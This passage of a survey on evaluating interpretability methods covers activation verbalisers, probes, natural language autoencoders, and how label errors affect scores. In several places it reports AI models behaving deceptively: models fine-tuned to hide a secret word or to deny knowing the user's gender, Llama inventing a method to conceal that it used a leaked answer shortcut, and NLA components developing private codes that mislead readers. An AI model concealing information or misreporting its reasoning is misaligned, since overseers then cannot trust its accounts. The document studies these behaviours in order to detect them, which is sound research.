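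A better test needs facts that the target model was trained on and the verbaliser was not. For the PersonaQA dataset, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one six attributes, including a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people. In the first version, the attributes suited the names. The verbaliser's answers about country were right 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the model given only the text.

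When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so that names were no longer a clue, the verbaliser's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. In a third version, with six made-up attributes, it scored zero on all of them.

The zero is hard to interpret by itself because, although the target model had learned the made-up facts, the vectors given to the verbaliser may not have contained them. Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained verbalisers did recover biographical facts that the target model had learned only through fine-tuning.

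Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the verbaliser, but not the target model, on the made-up facts. A verbaliser that reported only information from the target model should have failed. The verbaliser's answers still matched the made-up facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these matches may have occurred by chance.

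### Control tasks for trained readers

Researchers faced the same problem with probes before language models learned to read vectors. A probe may score well because it has learned the task from its training examples, even if the representation contributes little. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Take a dataset of words labelled by part of speech, and give each distinct word a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. "Table" might always be an adverb. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so Hewitt and Liang attribute any success on them to the probe. They then calculate

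selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy.

A language model can be a very unselective probe by this measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, and it reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. But the paper's other tests suggested the opposite, and it questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The vectors could also contribute, because a vector usually identifies its word, and the word determines the random tag.

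*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the design of the task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Unlike in the real task, the best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had an AUC 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average than probes trained on the shuffled labels,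 so they were using more than position.

Random tags don't suit a verbaliser that answers open questions, but the reversed PersonaQA test follows the same logic. The target model never learned the facts, so any above-chance success must come from the verbaliser.

### Models with a secret

Karvonen and colleagues tested their verbalisers on three kinds of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. The first kind consists of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that play the game Taboo. Each gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The second kind assumes the user is of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third, a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

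The first two secrets come from fine-tuning, so reconstructing the prompt would not reveal them. The third is encoded in the prompt, so a verbaliser that reconstructed the text would only have to decode the secret.

On Taboo, the verbaliser named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the encoded instructions, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces in a model's activations, which would make a planted secret easier to find than a natural one. Ordinary conversations make up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models to reduce this risk.

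A verbaliser that mentions certain words often can still name the right one by chance. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how often this happens. For each of the 20 Taboo models, they subtracted the original model's activation vector from the Taboo model's vector on the same neutral prompt, and had an NLA describe the difference four times. They then counted how often the descriptions named that model's secret word and how often they named each of the other 19 models' words.

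Most wrong words were rare. However, for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in at least one of the four descriptions in 40% of cases where the secret was a different word. "Song" was also common. If Blasi Núñez and colleagues had tested only the "book" model, they would have credited the NLA with finding the secret, even though it produces that word for many other models. Like a shuffled-label control, the comparison shows how much of a score depends on having the right pair. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing any description of a fine-tuned model with descriptions of other fine-tuned models.

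The same count can show whether extra training helps. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen NLA further on six of the Taboo models, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven models left out of training and tuning, the NLA then named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA had not just learned to mention more nouns, though "snow" appeared in up to 12.6% of descriptions for some models with a different secret.

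The number of prompts can also overstate the evidence. The secret word was often easiest to find at tokens before the user's message. A language model's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at each of these positions is the same for all 20 prompts. A 100% hit rate at one of them means the NLA read one vector correctly, not 20.

### AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) released AObench, a set of eleven tests for verbalisers that answer questions. Some tests have a definite answer, such as the secret word in Taboo, the numbers in a sum, or the answer a model would give to a multiple-choice question if interrupted partway through its reasoning. Others use a judge model to check whether answers are vague or contain invented details. The researchers adjust scores so that guessing gives 0. Karvonen and colleagues'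 original training recipe averaged 0.244, and an improved one averaged 0.435.

One direct test for text inversion gives the verbaliser vectors for the same tokens from two different contexts. Its answers should differ meaningfully. A verbaliser that recovers only those tokens will fail because it will give the same answer both times. But it could still pass by also reconstructing the earlier text, since the vectors contain some information about it.

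Bauer and colleagues also criticise LatentQA as training data. They think the answers to its questions are often hard to retrieve from the vectors, so training on them may teach a verbaliser to guess. In their replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's vectors. The label comes from the second part. Replacing LatentQA with this dataset raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, a larger gain than from any other single change.

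The most direct control would be a model trained the same way on the preceding text instead of vectors. Bauer and colleagues tried this once and found similar performance, but they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They add that even if the two performed equally well, verbalisers would still have some uses, such as finding out whether a particular vector contains a piece of information. On narrow tasks, their verbalisers matched linear probes but never clearly outperformed them.

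Low scores can mislead too. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original verbaliser was 50% accurate, no better than chance. It tended to answer "No". When the researchers instead ranked cases by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", its AUC was 0.83, so it had picked up considerable information.

The verbaliser also scored higher when given more vectors. When asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's vector and 2.10 from the vectors of the last 50 tokens. With about 20 vectors, it matched an ordinary model that had read the text.

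### Attributes that the model cannot state well

Another way to reduce the problem of text inversion is to choose attributes that the target model is bad at naming from the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that state or directly imply the answer.

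To check their choice, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify each attribute, using 32 phrasings of the question. They gave it either the document or an NLA's descriptions of a few vectors from its processing of the document. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document. Qwen had some ability to answer from the document, but reconstructing the text from the vectors and having Qwen judge it as usual could not explain the NLA's results.

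Another shortcut is still possible because the NLA's verbaliser is a copy of Qwen trained on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This training may have led it to infer things about authors in a way that ordinary Qwen doesn't. It could then reconstruct the text and infer the attributes from that. The attributes also stop being useful for testing more capable models, since Claude Opus 4.8 inferred them from the text alone much more accurately than Qwen did.

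For another test, Bazzani and Mossing took the label from the model's behaviour. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. The mark had influenced Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. The label can't be determined from the text alone because it depends on a second run without the mark.

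The NLA's results on this test stopped improving early in training, and changes to the training method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the vectors may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on two other models and found evidence against this explanation for those models. A linear probe could detect from the vector whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Testing a probe on the same vectors can therefore show whether the verbaliser left out information that the vectors contained.

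### Reconstruction and truth

Although NLAs seem to avoid the need for labels by comparing the reconstructed vector with the original, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the vector. They keep the descriptions readable with a warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style. The descriptions still contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king the text never mentions.

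Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify a vector. Suppose an NLA generates a description with two claims, that a vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the vector. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as it changed the reconstructed vector.

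Denamganaï proved a general version of this point. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and σ any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as swapping "cat" and "dog" everywhere. Apply σ to every description, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstructed vector and every score based on it stay the same, but a person who reads the descriptions now sees "dog" wherever the original had "cat". So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't rule out that high scores and accurate descriptions go together in the NLAs that training actually produces.

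There is evidence that an NLA's claims can be much less plausible with little loss in the variance it explains. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA from implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard NLA, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed single claims in the descriptions of a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of their specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test succeeded only 28% of the time at detecting a topic known to be in the vector. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score,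 while masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the descriptions' general subject.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts in which every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of this wording but still relied on the true claims. Denamganaï examined two public NLAs and found signs of private codes in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

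Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account of some aspect of the conversation and eight false versions with one or two altered claims. A judge model tried to pick the true account using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. The reported gain is 0% for a judge given evidence from an unrelated conversation and 100% for a judge that is always right. The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the NLA's descriptions, and 92% to 100% with the conversation. When an Activation Oracle's answers replaced the NLA's descriptions, the gain was 19%.

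The descriptions did much better when the judge only had to tell which conversation an account came from. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that reconstruction rewards identification. The Activation Oracle answered one general request without seeing the candidate accounts, so it might do better with specific questions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that the descriptions are connected to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the word to a state that affects the output. In their view, the steering tested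 the description, whereas the reconstruction score would have been just as high for false wording that identified the same vector.

They are less convinced by another experiment, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions by deleting single claims about the text. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that training rewards accuracy. But false claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if reconstruction depends on closeness in meaning. The rate of invented claims did not fall during training.

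Longer training can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs became worse at revealing a book's historical period after the first 100 training steps, while reconstruction kept improving. One possible reason is that descriptions can also improve reconstruction by quoting the text. A reconstructor they trained on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that received vectors from 12 consecutive positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions copied runs of 11 tokens on average.

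Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding truth directly. For the last 50 steps of training, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with likely continuations of it, and the verbaliser's reward rose for correct claims and fell for false ones. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they used a similar reward throughout training, false claims also became rarer, but mostly because the descriptions became vague. A description of an event run by a Korean language programme became an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Opus also could not check claims about the model's own thinking, so these did not affect the reward.

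## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the nine kinds of dataset covered so far.

| Kind of dataset | What is represented | Source of the label | Check on the label | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated images (Broden) | Units of image networks | People who outlined objects without seeing any unit | Crowd raters judged the labels that units received | Methods that match units to listed concepts | Missing concepts and incomplete masks |
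| Human descriptions | BERT clusters and vision neurons | People who saw inputs that the network treats alike | Agreement between annotators | Methods that name a unit | Labels may fail on inputs the annotators did not see |
| Machine-written descriptions | Neurons and SAE features of language models | A language model that read activating texts | A second language model, and people for small samples | Average label quality, and comparisons between describers | Many wrong labels, whose errors a describer can share |
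| Scoring items | Units, through texts that do or do not activate them | The unit's recorded activations | Rules that ignore the description, and shuffled descriptions | Descriptions, and the models that score them | Marks and positions can reveal the answer |
| Output neurons | Output neurons and trained probes | The training task | Accuracy on that task | Scores for labels | Hidden units rarely have one clear concept |
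| Built systems | Functions, small networks and artificial vectors | The maker's specification | Word lists from people, for functions about word meaning | Methods that name a unit or recover directions | May not resemble trained networks |
| Generated examples | SAE features, neurons and directions | The prompt given to the generator | Comparison with real images, for generated pictures | Methods that find, name or steer with a unit | Examples contain things the prompt did not mention |
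| Counterfactual pairs | Directions and groups of SAE features | The attribute that a swap or an edit changes | Whether the model knows the facts, and inspection of edited images | Methods that isolate one attribute | Changing one attribute often changes others |
| Vectors with statements | Whole activation vectors | The prompt, the surrounding text or fine-tuning | A model that receives only the text | Activation verbalisers | Many answers follow from the text alone |

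The labels are most certain for artificial functions and output neurons, but these are what researchers least need explained. For hidden units, a dataset contains either a person's interpretation of a sample of inputs or a reliable fact about the inputs, which may not match any unit.

Most of the checks cover only one half of a pair. If annotators agree, the label probably fits the inputs they saw, and if a reviewer accepts an edited photograph, the photograph is probably right. Neither result shows that the unit follows the concept on other inputs.

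Nearly all of these datasets also depend on a person or an automated system correctly labeling which inputs have the concept. Labeling errors lower the score of even a unit that detects the concept perfectly, often by more than one would expect.

### Label errors and the perfect unit

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 tokens carry a concept and that a unit activates on exactly those 1,000. A labeller misses 10% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the other 99,000. The labeller has then marked 1,890 tokens, and 990 of those marks, more than half, are wrong. The labels and the unit's activations share 900 tokens and together cover 1,990, so the unit's IoU is 900/1,990, or about 0.45, even though the unit is perfect and the labeller was right about 98.9% of the tokens.

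In general, if a share p of the inputs has the concept, the labeller misses a share m of those and wrongly marks a share f of the rest, a perfect unit has

IoU = (1 − m)p / (p + f(1 − p))

The next table keeps the misses at 10% and varies the false marks.

| Share of other tokens wrongly marked | False marks | IoU of the perfect unit | Correlation of the perfect unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
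| 0.1% | 99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 990 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 4,950 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 13% | 12,870 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The last row uses the error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured for individual crowd workers. Misses lower the IoU much less than false marks do. With 1% false marks, eliminating all misses would raise the IoU only from 0.45 to 0.50. Accepting more misses to remove false marks therefore makes sense for a rare concept. If two labellers make independent errors and a token counts only when both mark it, misses rise to 19%, but only about 10 false marks remain and the IoU rises to 0.80.

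A fixed threshold is biased against rare concepts. With the original error rates, a perfect unit for a concept on 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 would have an IoU of 0.83. It would pass a threshold of 0.5, while an equally good unit for the rarer concept would fail. Dataset makers could relabel a sample to estimate the error rates, then report how high a perfect unit would score. Relabelling finds false marks easily because they make up half of the marked tokens, but misses are harder to find because only about one in a thousand unmarked tokens is a miss.

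Label errors can also reverse a comparison between two units. Suppose a narrow unit activates on 600 of the 1,000 concept tokens and on nothing else, while a broad unit activates on all 1,000 and on 1,000 other tokens. Suppose also that the labeller makes the same errors as before, spread at random.

| Unit | IoU, correct labels | IoU, faulty labels | Correlation, correct labels | Correlation, faulty labels |
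|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Broad | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

By IoU, the narrow unit is better with correct labels and worse with faulty ones. Correlation keeps the right order, because random errors multiply every unit's correlation with a given concept by the same number:

(1 − m − f) × σ / σ′

where σ is the standard deviation of the correct marks and σ′ that of the faulty ones. Here the number is 0.65. This is a further reason to prefer correlation for finding the best unit for a concept. It doesn't help as much when choosing the best label for a unit, because the number is smaller for rarer concepts, which puts their labels at a disadvantage.

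All of this assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to when the units activate. If they are related, any score can be misleading. A unit that activated on exactly the 1,890 labelled tokens, mistakes included, would have an IoU of 1, more than twice that of the perfect unit. A method trained on labels from the same source has the same advantage.

### Concepts without a word

In these calculations, the concept was clear and only the marks were wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether a human concept can be the right answer for a unit at all.

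*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so they share some concepts but each also has concepts the other lacks. For example, move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised experts and may have relied on a pattern that no human player had thought of.

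Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also worry that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI reported a neuron whose activation largely tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the neuron tracks exactly what people call sentiment, but the two probably differ. To remind researchers of such differences, Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts and learning what they mean through use.

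Feldhus and Kopf apply the argument to datasets, where a list of human-labelled concepts leaves out any concept that people would not notice.

One objection is that a longer phrase can replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a description, but say it could be too cumbersome to use, as if people had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". Long descriptions make communication harder, but they are less of a problem in an answer key, where a label can be a whole sentence. Their argument is therefore stronger against fixed lists such as Broden's than against free descriptions.

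A follow-up experiment tested how well ordinary English can express what a model has learned. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's vector, using examples of one behaviour, such as answering in a single sentence. They asked the model what the word meant, put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. On average over seven behaviours, the new words produced 92% of the change found in the training examples. The longer explanations produced 83%, and the best one-word synonyms 39%.

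English was nearly as effective as the new word when the explanation could be longer than one word. But people already have names for all seven behaviours, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that only a machine has.

Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that led to single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. As a label, "lack" does well on a test of its effect on the model, but few readers would guess that it refers to short answers.

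### Matching sets of inputs

Researchers can measure the mismatch between human and machine concepts by treating both as sets. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it. Several units may cover the same concept, and one unit may cover several concepts.

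On this account, a unit is polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary. The Inception neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars has a definite set of inputs, but English has no word for them. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's argument that the neuron detects a shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, a dataset that labels it "cats and cars" describes its inputs fairly well but leaves out what they have in common.

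Zhang and colleagues used 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B to measure the mismatch for a very simple concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they found the features that were active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, then chose the one that was active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen features closely matched their letter.

The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and features often responded to tokens with the letter in second place. "The letter near the start" is a better label, but still inexact. A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, so much of the mismatch did not show up in the test set. The selection method probably explains some of the low match rate, since it guarantees that a feature covers most of the letter's tokens but not that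 it excludes others. A feature chosen by F1 might have matched more closely.

The features rarely matched human concept hierarchies either. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the feature for "st" should be active on a smaller subset of the tokens that activate the feature for "s". Of 58,104 such nested pairs of concepts, only 0.8% had features nested in the same way. In 39% of the pairs, the same feature served for both concepts.

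A concept may also lack a unit of its own for a geometric reason. In a standard SAE, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate the inputs with the concept from all others. Several features that must be active together can enclose a region, but only a convex one, with no dents or holes. In an artificial example by Zhang and colleagues, a concept surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.41 with one feature and 0.89 with seven.

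A benchmark that accepted only one feature per concept would count a concept spread across several features as a failure by the SAE, although the SAE can represent the concept quite well. The problem depends on the SAE's design. In standard SAEs, 13 of 15 concepts from real images and reviews reached their best F1 when several features were combined. But when Zhang and colleagues included TopK SAEs, whose features compete to be active, a single TopK feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15.

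### Recognising a pattern without naming it

If the difficulty lies in describing a unit in words, one solution is to test its interpretability without a description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if they can't say what the activating texts have in common. In their main test, the evaluator sees five short texts with some tokens highlighted. Four activate the feature, and the evaluator tries to find the one that does not, called the intruder. Random guessing would find it 20% of the time.

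The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and found the intruder 64% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Claude mostly scored lower than they did, which suggests it was not using patterns too convoluted for humans to notice.

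Dropping the label also removes the choices that go into writing it, such as which explainer to use and how many examples it is given. But these choices may matter less for ranking features than one might expect. In the same comparison, the correlation with human intruder scores was 0.77 for fuzzing, which uses a written label, 0.75 for a language model's intruder scores, and 0.48 for detection.

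The intruder test may share a flaw with fuzzing, in that an evaluator might pick out the intruder by its highlighting without recognising any concept. The program highlights random tokens in the intruder, as many as the activating texts have on average, rounded down, so the highlighting might look arbitrary or its amount unusual. Chen's rules for finding cues in fuzzing items could be used to measure how often such cues identify the intruder.

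Another version of the test used five texts that all activated the same feature, with one taken from a different part of the feature's activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating text among strong ones up to 51% of the time. If most features stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, weakly and strongly activating texts should look alike, so Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features are not of this kind. This is relevant to datasets that record concepts only as present or absent, because their labels omit whatever distinguishes weakly activating texts from strongly activating ones.

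Researchers can use the test to compare SAEs, and a dataset maker could use it to discard units with no recognisable pattern before paying for labels. But it can't replace a label in testing a describer, because a person could find every intruder for a unit that responds to pets without deciding whether "dog", "pet" or "animal" describes it best.

### Behaviour as the right answer

A dataset can also take its correct answers from the model's behaviour. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a decoder to answer questions about how Llama 3.1 8B behaves. The encoder reads Llama's activation vectors and keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. The decoder, a language model, uses these concepts to answer the questions. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many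 questions.

Training began with ordinary web text, which requires no labels. Llama read 32 tokens, the encoder received the vectors for the last 16, and the decoder had to predict the 16 tokens that followed in the text. The decoder was therefore trained to predict the text rather than Llama's behaviour. The researchers also tried training it to match Llama's own predictions, with slightly worse results. As with other verbalisers, a decoder could do well at this stage by reconstructing the text Llama had read and continuing it.

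In the second stage, the decoder learned to answer questions about what Llama assumed about a user's attributes, such as marital status. The dataset kept only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions consistently fitted the attribute. The label therefore records how the model behaved, and nobody had to decide what any unit represents.

In one test, Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, it usually made up a clever method. The decoder reported the shortcut much more often than Llama did. But the most successful version of the decoder received the full vectors instead of the list of concepts, so a person could not have traced its answers to particular concepts.

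The researchers returned to human-readable labels to check the decoder's claims. About half the time, the decoder's output attributed Llama's refusal of harmful requests to concern about legal liability, whereas Llama's own answers usually mentioned the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a machine-written label that mentioned legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support, but it is weak because the same label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many texts unrelated to liability. Comparing how often it is active on harmful and harmless requests would help.

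Another claim has better evidence. When Llama wrongly said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder's output mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error.

### The case for human concepts

Concepts that help a decoder may not help a person. In one of the conversations, Llama had assumed the user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder can learn to read these as signs of a male user, but they give a person only a hint. When Huang and colleagues added known concepts to Llama's activations, an ordinary SAE's labels named those concepts directly more often than the new encoder's labels did. They write that the concepts would be readable by design if the decoder were a person, and that a language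 model is a very rough stand-in for a person.

Defenders of human labels start from the purpose of an explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues say it should approximate the unit's behaviour in terms people can understand. Paulo and Belrose do without verbal explanations, but they still regard human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a language model's judgments only to the extent that those judgments agree with people's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also ultimately rely on human understanding. Their best evidence that people can learn machine concepts is a study that took new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

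The strength of this defence depends on the use. If a system only has to warn of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers), users can judge it by how often its warnings are right, whatever concepts it uses internally. But someone deciding whether the model refused for a good reason needs concepts they can understand.

But an understandable label can still be incorrect. Everyone understands "starts with b", and anyone who relied on it would be wrong about "getBean". If a label is an approximation, a dataset can store a measurement of how well it fits. A describer that gives a different label would then be right if its label better predicts the unit on new inputs, for example if its label had a correlation of 0.6 with the unit's activations and the stored label had 0.5.
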